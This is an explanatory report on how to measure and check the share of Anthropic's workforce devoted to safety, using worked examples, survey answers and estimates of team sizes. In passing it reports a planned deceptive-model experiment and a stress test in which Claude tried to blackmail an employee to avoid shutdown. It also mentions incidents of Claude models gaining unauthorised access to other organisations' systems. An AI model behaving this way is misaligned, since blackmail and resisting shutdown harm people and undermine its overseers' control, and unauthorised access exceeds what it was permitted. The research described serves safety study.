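# Anthropic's claimed share of staff working on safety, and how outsiders check it

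## What a safety share measures and why people ask it of Anthropic

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are now chief executive and president. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who say the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took AI safety too lightly, though some also mention personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It released Claude in March 2023 (Financial Express, 2026) and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on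 19 November 2026. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the listing made it the first publicly traded company whose business is frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

Given this history, people ask what share of Anthropic's staff works on safety. This safety share is the number of employees someone counts as working on safety, divided by a stated total, such as all staff or technical staff, on a stated date. Two people can calculate very different percentages for the same workforce without either making a mistake, because they may count different employees as safety staff or divide by different totals.

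### Whom to count

The narrow count includes only people who research alignment and interpretability. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. In July 2023 Vox described an alignment project planned by Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic. He would build a version of Claude with a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a goal hidden from the user, which was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training method, in which developers steer a model with human judgments of its answers, and see whether the deception survived. Few people would dispute that a job like Hubinger's belongs in any count of safety staff.

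The middle count adds people who test models for dangerous capabilities and people who build defences against catastrophic misuse. Typical examples are biologists who check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, security researchers who measure how well it breaks into computers, and engineers who build filters to block requests for help with weapons. At Anthropic, a group called the Frontier Red Team does the testing.

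The broad count also includes usage-policy enforcement, security, safety policy and compliance. It covers analysts who close fraudsters' accounts, engineers who protect the company's models from theft, policy specialists who write proposals for regulation and lawyers who check that the company obeys existing rules. Banks and social networks employ people in most of these jobs too, so people can dispute whether the jobs belong in a safety share.

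Real teams do not always fit these definitions. Anthropic's Safeguards function covers usage policy, misuse detection, enforcement and protective filters, so some of its staff belong in the middle count and others only in the broad one. On its *Societal Impacts* team page, Anthropic describes research into how Claude affects people's thinking, work and relationships, and says it uses the findings to improve its models and products. This work is not alignment research, defence against catastrophe, enforcement or compliance, so a strict reading leaves the team out of all three counts, although many people would call the work safety research.

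All three counts leave out the engineers who train frontier models, though one could argue for including them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox that progress in safety research depends heavily on whether researchers can run experiments on frontier models. If he is right, safety researchers need these engineers' work. The counts exclude the engineers because they would do the same work at a company with no interest in safety, and a share that included them would mostly measure how much of the company builds AI.

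### One workforce, several percentages

A hypothetical company of 1,000 employees shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 25 people do alignment research, 15 do interpretability, 20 test models for dangerous capabilities and 30 build defences against catastrophic misuse. Another 35 enforce the usage policy, 30 work in security, 10 in safety policy and 15 in compliance. The remaining 820 train models, build and sell products, and run the offices. Suppose also that 560 of the 1,000 are technical staff (engineers and researchers).

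| Count | People it adds | Total | Share of all 1,000 staff | Share of 560 technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 25 alignment, 15 interpretability | 40 | 4% | 7% |
| Middle | 20 capability testing, 30 misuse defences | 90 | 9% | 16% |
| Broad | 35 enforcement, 30 security, 10 safety policy, 15 compliance | 180 | 18% | 24% |

The last column gives each count as a share of the 560 technical staff, so it includes only safety staff with technical jobs. Everyone in the narrow and middle counts has a technical job. In the broad count, the policy specialists, the compliance staff and, we assume, 20 of the enforcement analysts do not. That leaves 135 of the 180 people, or 24% of 560. Dividing all 180 by 560 would give 32%, which isn't a meaningful share because the 180 includes people the 560 leaves out.

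The proportion of technical staff in the example comes from Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the company's staff in about a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. A shift like that raises safety's share of technical staff even when the number of safety staff doesn't change. If the invented company had 1,000 employees in both years, with 90 in the middle count, safety's share of all staff would stay at 9%. But if its technical staff fell from 610 to 560, safety's share of technical staff would rise from just under 15% to 16%.

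The date matters for similar reasons, since a percentage from 2022 is of little use for describing the company in 2026. Anthropic described itself as a team of around 40 people in April 2022. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, as reported in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### People, teams and hours

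This section has so far counted people by their main job, which is the simplest unit. Statements about safety staffing often use other units, and readers can easily confuse them.

The number of teams is the least informative measure. A company may announce that it has five safety teams without giving the size of any of them, so readers can't calculate a percentage. Team names are also a rough guide to what members do, since a safety team may employ a product manager, and a safety researcher may work in the group that trains the models. Job titles don't show who works on safety at Anthropic, which calls most of its engineers and researchers "member of technical staff" whatever they work on.

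A full-time equivalent is the amount of work one person does in a full working week, so two people who each give half their time count as one. If 20 of the 90 people in the middle count spend half their week on product work, the company has 80 full-time equivalents on safety, or 8%. If 200 engineers elsewhere in the company also each spend a tenth of their time on safety tests before a new model comes out, they add 20 full-time equivalents and raise the figure to 10%. A spokesperson who counted everyone with some involvement could add the 200 to the 90 and say that 29% of employees work on safety. That would be true, but a listener would probably assume that all 290 work mostly on safety.

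Headcount has also become a weaker guide to effort because employees now use AI agents. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents (Claude programs carrying out tasks for employees) worked 6 hours at Anthropic for every hour employees worked. Financial Express reports a ratio of 19 to 1 in the research organisations. If the invented company had the same overall ratio, and its 90 safety staff used agents as heavily as Anthropic's researchers do, those staff and their agents would account for about 26% of all hours worked there, human and machine together. If the safety staff had only two agent hours for each of their own, the share would be about 4%. Neither figure is a better safety share than 9%, because an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, but the gap between them shows how much the work behind a fixed headcount can change.

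A safety share based on staff does not measure computing power. Computing and infrastructure were Anthropic's largest expense in the first half of 2026, at $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If Kaplan is right that safety research depends on experiments with frontier models, a large group of researchers with little computing power may achieve less than a small group with plenty of it.

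### Who wants the number

Despite these defects, several groups have good reason to want the figure. Job applicants are the most direct case. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good it can. For people with that background, taking a job at an AI company is partly a moral decision, and it helps to know whether safety researchers there are a large group or a small one in a company that mostly sells software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions over about a year. Former employees also told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

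Investors have their own reasons to ask about the safety share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its IPO prospectus, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company may therefore spend money on safety work that brings in no revenue. Some shareholders will see those salaries as a cost, while others will see them as protection, since the first of the filing's 88 risk factors, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Both groups would want to know how large the commitment is. thezvi complains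 that Anthropic uses the filing to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and staffing is one of the few such sacrifices that an outsider could hope to express as a single number.

Anthropic concedes that policymakers lack information about what happens inside AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it argues that the public and governments need better visibility, and it offers three measurements: how much AI research AI systems perform themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The number of safety staff is not among them. A safety share is appealing because anyone can understand it and, in principle, compare it across companies, but the comparison works only if every company uses the same definitions. If one firm published a share of 4% using a narrow definition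 and a rival published 18% using a broad one, the two might have identical workforces, and a legislator who rewarded the rival would be rewarding its choice of definition.

Critics ask because they suspect that safety has become a slogan. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the stock market listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. That makes the question more important, because customers and regulators need some measure of safety to compare the companies. But the protesters demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI systems on their own,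 and even a high safety share would not meet that demand.

### Staffing and results

A safety share measures how much of a company's staff works on safety, which is only loosely connected to how safe its models are. Part of the reason is that researchers do not yet know which of their methods work. When Hubinger presented his plan to build a deceptive Claude, Kaplan warned him not to assume that the deception would survive training, because standard methods might remove it. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that if the deception vanished, the team could not be sure it had tried hard enough to create it. Forty capable people could spend a year on such questions and still not know how safe the next model will be. Anthropic's own experience, as described in the risk factor about misaligned behaviour, is similar. Its models misbehaved although it had employed safety researchers from the start.

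The percentage can also rise without any additional safety work. If the invented company dismissed 250 salespeople, its middle count would go from 9% to 12% with the same 90 people. A higher percentage doesn't always mean more people working on safety, either. A company of 100 with 20 safety staff has a share of 20%, more than double that of the invented company, but fewer than a quarter as many safety staff. Having a smaller sales department doesn't make a powerful model any easier to make safe.

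A safety share also doesn't measure how much authority safety staff have. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Whether a company does this depends on who can stop a project and whether managers listen to them, so a company with a safety share of 4% might delay training when one with 18% would go ahead.

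## What Anthropic and its leaders have said about safety staffing

Anthropic's leaders often talk about safety, but usually in terms of the company's purpose, research and decisions. A limited web search in late November 2026 found no on-the-record statement from the company or its leaders of what percentage of its staff or research effort goes into safety. The closest it found to a headcount was a figure for the number of teams. The search did not cover podcasts, forum comments or transcripts of congressional hearings, so it may have missed such a statement.

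### Statements by the founders

In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), for a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive said the company aims to lead by example in developing and publishing techniques that make AI systems safer and more controllable, and to deploy those techniques in the most advanced models. This describes the company as a whole and doesn't show how many employees worked on safety rather than on building, running and selling models, though a senator could easily have concluded from it that most worked on safety.

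Anthropic set out its research strategy the same year in a blog post, *Core Views on AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarised the post in its *AI Safety Index 2024*. The summary lists six priority areas, including interpretability, testing for dangerous failures and evaluating societal impact. Since Anthropic treats the study of AI's effects on society as safety research, any safety staffing percentage it gives might include people whom all three counts in the previous section leave out.

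In early 2025 Amodei had a good opportunity to give a figure. At an event that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, its president, Mike Froman, said a cynic would call the company's mission marketing and asked for specific examples. Amodei gave four, and only one was about staff. He said Anthropic had kept an interpretability team for about four years in which its work had no commercial value. The other examples were the following:

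- constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles;
- a delay of roughly six months in releasing the first Claude;
- the responsible scaling policy, under which Anthropic must add safeguards as its models become more dangerous.

Outsiders can partly check what he said about the interpretability team because Anthropic published the team's work. The publications show that the narrow count was never zero, but not how many people were on the team.

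Amodei also called AI safety "the highest-level focus" of the company in an interview for *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), which Fortune published on 2 December 2025. A company can put safety first while employing far more people to do other things, so the remark doesn't show what share of staff work on safety. Kahn reported that Anthropic was hiring large numbers of salespeople, customer support engineers and marketing staff at the time, as well as more researchers.

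Two months later, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good (Fortune, 2026). That figure covers only his own time, and culture includes much besides safety, so it can't be used as the share of staff working on safety.

### The 60 research teams

In November 2025, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Anthropic. The written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, says in the programme's own words that Anthropic has about 60 research teams working to identify threats, build safeguards and study AI's potential economic effects. CBS doesn't attribute the figure to Amodei or a spokesperson, so it isn't clear who counted the teams or what they counted as a team.

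Neither CBS nor Kahn gives an average team size, so estimating the share of staff on these teams requires a guess. If the 60 teams had 5 to 10 people each, they would have 300 to 600 members. Kahn put Anthropic's total staff at about 2,300 a couple of weeks later, so that would be 13% to 26%. With three people each, the teams would have 180 members, or 8%.

Some of the teams also study economics. That work may be valuable, but an economist who measures how AI changes hiring isn't doing alignment research or building defences against catastrophic misuse. CBS doesn't break the 60 down by subject. The table below shows what would happen if a quarter of them worked on economics, which is an invented proportion.

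| People per team | Staff if all 60 teams work on safety | Staff if 45 teams do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 (8% of 2,300) | 135 (6%) |
| 5 | 300 (13%) | 225 (10%) |
| 10 | 600 (26%) | 450 (20%) |

The figure of 60 teams can therefore give a share anywhere from 6% to 26%. The top of the range looks doubtful. Anthropic's own employment figures suggest that about 60% of its staff, or roughly 1,400 people, had technical jobs around that time. If 600 of them were on these teams, about 800 would have been left to train Claude, run it for some 300,000 business customers and build every other product. That is possible, but it is more likely that the teams were smaller, or that the 60 included groups that also worked on making Claude more capable. CBS introduced viewers to only a few of the researchers: Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, Joshua Batson of the interpretability team, and Amanda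 Askell, who tries to teach Claude ethics and good character.

### What Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic about staffing. It compiles evidence on each large AI company, sends the companies a survey and has independent experts grade the companies. In its 2024 index, the institute reported that Google DeepMind's team on existential risk had 30 to 50 staff, and it cited a Fortune report that 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so researchers on the safety of highly advanced AI had left that year. The same comparison included no staff number for Anthropic.

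The following summer Anthropic did not return the survey, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek also did not respond, while OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did.

Anthropic did answer the next edition, and its full reply is public in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). Question 27 concerned teams whose main work is technical AI safety research, with examples such as interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. The institute asked each company to do three things:

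- name the teams;
- separate immediate product safety from longer-term research;
- give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers, counting each person once, by main team.

Anthropic replied that, in keeping with its "origin as a safety research lab", it had multiple teams working on AI safety research. It listed alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team, safeguards "and more", with links. It gave no number and didn't separate product safety from longer-term research. Because the list ends with "and more", it's unclear whether it includes, for example, the researchers who study Claude's effects on society.

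An answer to the institute's question as posed would have been close to a middle count of technical staff. Anyone could then have divided that count by the company's total headcount, which journalists already reported.

OpenAI was no more forthcoming. It named two leaders and listed subteams and projects without their sizes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which prints the companies' replies side by side. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, reported 20 to 30 people.

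The Future of Life Institute repeated the question for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, and Anthropic sent almost the same answer word for word. OpenAI again named only teams, as did Meta, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. Z.ai gave "10+", apparently half its 2025 figure or less, but its two answers covered different teams. In 2025 it listed its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant, includes a lot of ordinary product work. In 2026 Z.ai listed only a Safety Center. If Anthropic had given a number, readers would also have needed to check which teams it covered.

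Anthropic's silence doesn't show that its safety teams are small. The institute told companies that they could skip questions, asked them not to share confidential information and warned that it would publish every response. A company might keep the size of its research groups confidential because rivals could use it to infer its research priorities. The graders did not require the figure, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the 2026 edition, a C+.

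Still, Anthropic has now twice declined to answer a clear question on a subject where it claims to lead. When CBS asked Amodei about the criticism that the company's approach is safety theatre, he replied that some of what Anthropic says "just can be verified now", while some depends on the future. Anthropic could let outsiders verify now how many people work on the four named teams.

### Whether safety is part of everyone's job

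A company might choose not to publish a number because safety work isn't confined to safety teams, so any number would mislead. Anthropic comes close to this position on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world* (as of 23 November 2026), where it calls itself "safety-first" and describes building reliable, trustworthy and secure systems as "our collective responsibility". It also says that its engineers do lots of research, its researchers do lots of engineering, and all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author.

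Some of this is a fair caution about counting safety staff by job title. If engineers and researchers really do each other's work, a count of people with "safety" or "research" in their titles will miss some who contribute to safety papers. The company is also describing an attitude it wants from every employee, and a careless engineer outside the safety teams could undo those teams' work, for instance by leaving a model's files unprotected.

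Counting everyone at Anthropic as working on safety puts the safety share of its staff at 100%, and the share would stay there even if the company dismissed its whole alignment team. Any supplier of business software would also claim that its products are reliable, trustworthy and secure, so a rival with no alignment researchers could publish the same statement.

The claim would be more informative if it meant that every employee spends some time on safety, which someone could in principle measure. In the invented company of 1,000 employees, suppose the 910 people outside the middle count each spend 2% of their working time on safety, which is less than an hour a week. They add about 18 full-time equivalents to the 90 people in the middle count, and the share rises from 9% to 11%. If they each spend 10%, or half a day a week, they add 91 and the share doubles to 18%. The result depends mostly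 on how much time these other employees spend on safety, a figure that nobody outside Anthropic knows for its own staff and that Anthropic may never have measured. Even with timesheets, honest managers could disagree about whether an engineer who spends a morning fixing a bug that makes Claude ignore instructions is working on safety or on the product.

Shared responsibility could also mean that any employee can raise the alarm and expect managers to listen. Outsiders can check parts of this. The institute noted in its 2024 index that Anthropic had a policy letting employees anonymously tell a designated officer about concerns with how it was carrying out its responsible scaling policy. One such report may do more for safety than a month of a researcher's work. But the policy covers what employees may do, so counting everyone entitled to report would again give the entire workforce.

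If Amodei spends a third of his time on company culture, as he has said, and if part of the aim is to make salespeople and product engineers take risks seriously, then he is putting effort into safety that would not show up in a staff count. That effort may or may not work.

### Research that serves safety and capability at once

A better argument for Anthropic than the one about collective responsibility is that some of its research makes Claude both safer and more useful, so dividing staff into safety and commercial groups misrepresents what they do. Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and building models that appeal to businesses.

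Constitutional AI, for example, is alignment research in which Anthropic's researchers write down principles and use them to train Claude. The principles come from sources as varied as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kahn also credits the method with part of Claude's success with business customers, many of whom believe Claude is harder to push into harmful answers. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, told him that customers ask whether the model does what they told it to do, which is almost the same question alignment researchers ask.

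One of Anthropic's stress tests shows how safety and commercial work overlap. Researchers set Claude up as an assistant with control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude found messages showing that someone was about to shut it down and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. Batson's interpretability team then looked at activity inside the model and found patterns that it described as panic. Anthropic says it has since made changes and that Claude did not attempt blackmail when retested. The time spent on this problem served both safety researchers, who want to know whether an AI system will resist being shut down, and businesses, which don't want an email assistant that threatens their staff.

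Because of this overlap, any count depends on where one draws the line. Suppose that 60 of the 820 people outside the broad count in the invented company work full time in a product group on making the model follow instructions more reliably. If an outsider decides that this is alignment research, the narrow count rises from 40 people to 100, or from 4% to 10% of staff. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a count by team name leaves such people out.

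Kaplan told Vox that safety research depends on experiments with frontier models. By that reasoning, the engineers who build the models would count as safety staff too. Hubinger's team made its deceptive Claude from a version that other employees had already trained, which supports Kaplan's argument. Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist, added that research needs contact with an external source of truth, which for AI safety means the models themselves.

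Vox pointed out that this reasoning is convenient for a company that wants to raise billions of dollars. It is also too broad, because safety researchers depend on the electricity supply as well as on the engineers who train Claude, and nobody counts power station workers as safety staff.

The overlap between safety and sales also makes Anthropic's safety share a poorer measure of how much the company gives up for safety, which is often what people who ask about the share want to know. Anthropic gives up little by doing research that helps sell Claude, and a competitor that cared only about revenue might hire the same people to do it. Interpretability is stronger evidence of commitment because, by Amodei's account, it earned nothing for about four years. But he also told Froman that its commercial value was beginning to appear in the distance. If he is right, the interpretability team will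 become weaker evidence of sacrifice as its work becomes more useful to customers, even if its members keep doing the same research.

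## How large the alignment, interpretability and red-team groups are

When Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, it named alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and safeguards as safety research teams. Of these, reporters have published a size only for the Frontier Red Team. They have also published one for the societal impacts team, which Anthropic did not name. A limited web search in late November 2026 found no headcount from Anthropic, a team member or a reporter for alignment science or interpretability, the teams at the centre of the narrow count. Safeguards combines misuse defence with ordinary enforcement, so its size would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic published it.

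### Alignment science

Anthropic describes two kinds of work on its alignment team's page. Some researchers develop the methods, datasets and practice environments used to train Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and shape the persona it presents to users. Others test whether models stay honest and harmless in many situations, and investigate unexpected behaviour. One of the team's reports assesses four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

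Jan Leike co-leads the team, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He previously co-led the Superalignment team at OpenAI. When he left in May 2024, he said publicly that safety there had taken second place to new products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Leike writes on his own website that his team at Anthropic is researching how to align an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would do safety research itself. This work includes scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise work that people can't easily check, and weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker supervisor. The team also tries to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

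Evan Hubinger, who planned the deceptive version of Claude, also leads the Alignment Science team, according to Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from September 2026. With at least two leaders, the team probably has more than a handful of members, but outsiders can't infer more than that from the titles. Olson also writes that Anthropic doesn't appear to have many more staff dedicated to safety than its rivals. She gives no numbers, so readers can't tell whether she means headcount or share of staff, and a rival with three times as many employees could match Anthropic on one but not the other.

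Even with an official headcount for the team, someone would have to decide which members belong in the narrow count. In January 2026 the team hired Andrea Vallone from OpenAI, where she had led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. Some of this work may be alignment research, because a model that encourages a distressed user isn't doing what its developers intended, but any company with a popular chatbot has to solve the same problem. The same is true of the work on Claude's persona. Depending on how strictly the counter defines safety work, the count might include anywhere from half the team to all of it.

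*PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Its short list of those who do includes the Alignment Research Center (a small nonprofit), parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered academics, but not Anthropic. It classes capability tests, risk assessments, demonstrations of misbehaviour and training current models to behave well as indirect work. Under this definition, Anthropic's narrow count could fall to zero.

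A commenter objected that the list includes speculative interpretability research at the Alignment Research Center but leaves out people who build on current interpretability methods. They also said that researchers who make today's models more honest are learning how oversight works in practice. The objection is persuasive for a staff count, because one can count alignment researchers without deciding whether their methods will work on much more powerful systems.

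### Interpretability

The interpretability team tries to work out what happens inside AI models. In an essay on his website, Amodei writes that for decades most people assumed this was impossible and treated the models as black boxes. He credits Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who built up this research at the company, as one of the first to attempt a systematic research programme to understand their inner workings.

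The team publishes a lot, which makes the missing headcount more surprising. Besides full papers, it publishes informal notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* series. In the June 2026 edition, the team asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, and says it will probably never write a paper about some of them. The notes carry their authors' names, so outsiders can identify some of the researchers, but not necessarily the whole team.

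### The Frontier Red Team

The Frontier Red Team tests what AI systems can do now and tries to anticipate what they will be able to do next. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and says the team also builds prototype defences. In one project the researchers used Claude to prove security properties in more than 100 open-source software libraries within a few weeks. They have also launched a service that scans open-source software for vulnerabilities if its maintainers sign up.

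Logan Graham has led the team since November 2022, according to the biography he supplied for a US House of Representatives hearing in December 2025. In it, Graham (2025) says he is responsible for "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". "Enhancing" may refer only to improving a model's performance in order to measure it properly, which testers often have to do. If they ask a model to find a software flaw without giving it suitable tools, for example, they may wrongly conclude that it can't. But the word could instead mean that the team also helps make Claude more capable. In that case, part of its time would not be safety work, and the whole team might not belong in the middle count.

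Two figures for the team's size are public. According to a summary of a December 2024 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner, the team had grown to 11 people. The news digest 1440, citing Fortune, puts it at about 15 researchers. The digest is undated, but the higher number suggests that it is the later of the two. The figures may also cover different things, since Fortune's count of researchers could leave out a few engineers or managers.

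The team's exact size makes little difference to the safety share. Even if the team had doubled from 15 to 30 people by the end of September 2026, it would have been about 0.6% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, and the extra 15 people would have moved the middle count by well under one percentage point.

### Societal impacts

The best figure for any of these teams is for societal impacts. The Verge reported in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* that the team had nine people out of a total staff of more than 2,000, or less than half a percent. The figure dates from around 4 December 2025, when Decoder released a podcast episode on the same team, *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything*.

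Deep Ganguli built the team over about four years. Its researchers have written papers on AI's economic effects, its persuasiveness, and ways to reduce discrimination and election risks. The Verge notes that OpenAI and Meta have safety teams for direct harms, such as scams and bioweapons, but no direct equivalent of this team. Ganguli told the reporter that his job is to find "inconvenient truths" about AI and share them with Anthropic's leaders and the public. According to the summary of the Decoder episode, the team has had trouble ensuring that its findings directly change Anthropic's products.

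The nine people on the societal impacts team, the best-documented team, fall outside all three counts. Anyone who wanted to include them would need to check what the team now covers. The Verge credited it with research on economic effects, but Anthropic's website now lists a separate economics team with its own publications. Either group may have changed since the reporter counted.

The two known team sizes also suggest that the 60 or so research teams CBS reported were smaller units than the ones described here. Sixty teams of nine people would have made up 23% of Anthropic's staff at the time, and sixty teams of 15 would have made up an implausible 39%. The alignment team's two kinds of work, for example, could easily involve several small teams each, so the 60 small teams and half a dozen large ones could consist of the same people.

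### Counting people from author lists

Researchers sign their papers, so an outsider can estimate the size of a team by counting the people who sign. The method has four steps:

1. Collect everything the team published over twelve months, including informal notes.
2. Remove co-authors who work for other organisations, and remove fellows, who do research with Anthropic on temporary contracts.
3. Merge duplicates, so that someone with five papers counts once.
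4. Separate the people who signed only one paper, and check whether each of them belongs to the team.

The June 2026 Circuits Updates show what the second step involves. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson wrote one of the posts, on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can more easily interpret. Nick Turner edited it. The title includes the words "Anthropic Fellows Program", so at least one of the three authors is presumably a fellow, and the others may be staff who supervised the work. The byline doesn't distinguish fellows from staff. If Turner is on the staff, the post adds between one and three people to the interpretability team's total. An outsider would have to look up each person's career to narrow that down, then do the same for every other post and paper of the year.

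The main difficulty in counting alignment researchers is that they move between organisations and often work with outsiders. For example, Leike's website includes among his selected publications *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper with six authors that came out of his work at OpenAI. Someone who counted from the team leader's papers, rather than the team's, would add his five co-authors to Anthropic's alignment staff. Some of them may have followed him there, but the author list doesn't show whether they did.

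An online directory of AI researchers has a page titled *Anthropic* that lists 134 researchers and the number of reports each has signed. The list includes Ryan Greenblatt, with two reports, although his own entry describes him as chief scientist of Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organisation. The directory also covers researchers of all kinds, so 134 would not be a count of safety staff even if everyone listed worked at Anthropic.

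A made-up example shows how the errors combine. Suppose the hypothetical company's alignment team has 25 members and publishes eight papers in a year, with 70 author credits in total. Outside co-authors account for 12 credits and fellows for 8, which leaves 50. Those 50 credits belong to 26 employees, of whom 17 appear on at least two papers and 9 on only one.

The outsider now has to decide which of the nine people to count. Suppose that five belong to other teams and helped with a single experiment, while four are alignment researchers who published only once. Counting all nine gives a team of 26, and counting none of them gives 17. Checking each person gives 21, the correct number of alignment researchers who published that year. The real team has 25 members, but four spent the year on work the company never published.

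The crude count of 26 is closest to the true figure of 25, but only because it wrongly includes five people and misses four, so the errors nearly cancel out. An outsider couldn't know that, and the errors might not cancel the next year. The same team could appear to have 17 people or 26, which is 1.7% or 2.6% of the company's 1,000 employees.

Counting the names on papers tends to overstate a team's size. A full year of author lists includes everyone who was on the team at any point, so a team that loses five members and hires five replacements can look five people larger than it ever was. Managers and founders sometimes appear on papers from several teams. Engineers who mainly train models may appear because they supplied one.

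Counting paper authors can also understate a group's size. Recent hires may not have published yet, and some safety work never becomes a paper because it would reveal how to get around a defence or how Anthropic trains Claude. This probably affects the Frontier Red Team most, since a detailed account of a model's ability to help with an attack could be dangerous to publish. Engineers elsewhere often go uncredited, but Anthropic says all its papers have engineers as authors, which would reduce that source of undercounting. The count would still miss people who never work on a paper.

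The method therefore works best as a check. If Anthropic said its interpretability team had 150 people, but only 40 employees had been credited on the team's work in a year, outsiders would have good reason to ask what the other 110 were doing.

### An outside estimate of 40 people

In September 2025 a writer who had been estimating the size of the AI safety field since 2022 published a new count. About 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety worldwide by that estimate, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 in related work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. The technical list covered 70 organisations, two of which had closed, and included 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. On those figures Anthropic had the most technical safety researchers of the three, about 6% of the world total.

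The writer searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. This is reasonable for a small nonprofit that lists its staff, but it doesn't work for Anthropic, because its website shows teams without listing their members. For the big companies, the writer instead estimated how many full-time people it would take to produce their research agendas and publications.

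One commenter, surprised at how small the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were, asked how the writer had reached them. The writer replied that they had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that the count might be too low because both companies had grown quickly. They conceded that it also left out staff who work on safety only some of the time, who could add a lot to the total if there were many of them.

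Two other details suggest that 40 was too low. The writer's figure of 30 for Google DeepMind is at the bottom of the 30 to 50 that the Future of Life Institute had reported a year earlier for that company's existential risk team alone. The spreadsheet also gave each organisation a single category and put Anthropic under interpretability. This may only have been a label for the company's best-known research, but if the writer had mainly the interpretability team in mind when choosing the number, it would leave out most of the alignment team.

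If the narrow count were 40, it would have been about 1.7% of Anthropic's roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025. Adding 15 for the Frontier Red Team gives 55, or 2.4%, which still excludes Safeguards. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, found 119 safety staff at the company by searching public profiles using a much broader definition.

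Another forum participant, who had made spreadsheets of safety organisations over several years, guessed that about 55% of the safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent, worked at Anthropic. This is far above the 6% figure partly because the 6% is a share of technical researchers worldwide, while the 55% is a share of one movement. Other people can't check the 55% without first agreeing on how talented everyone is.

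### Counting publications instead of people

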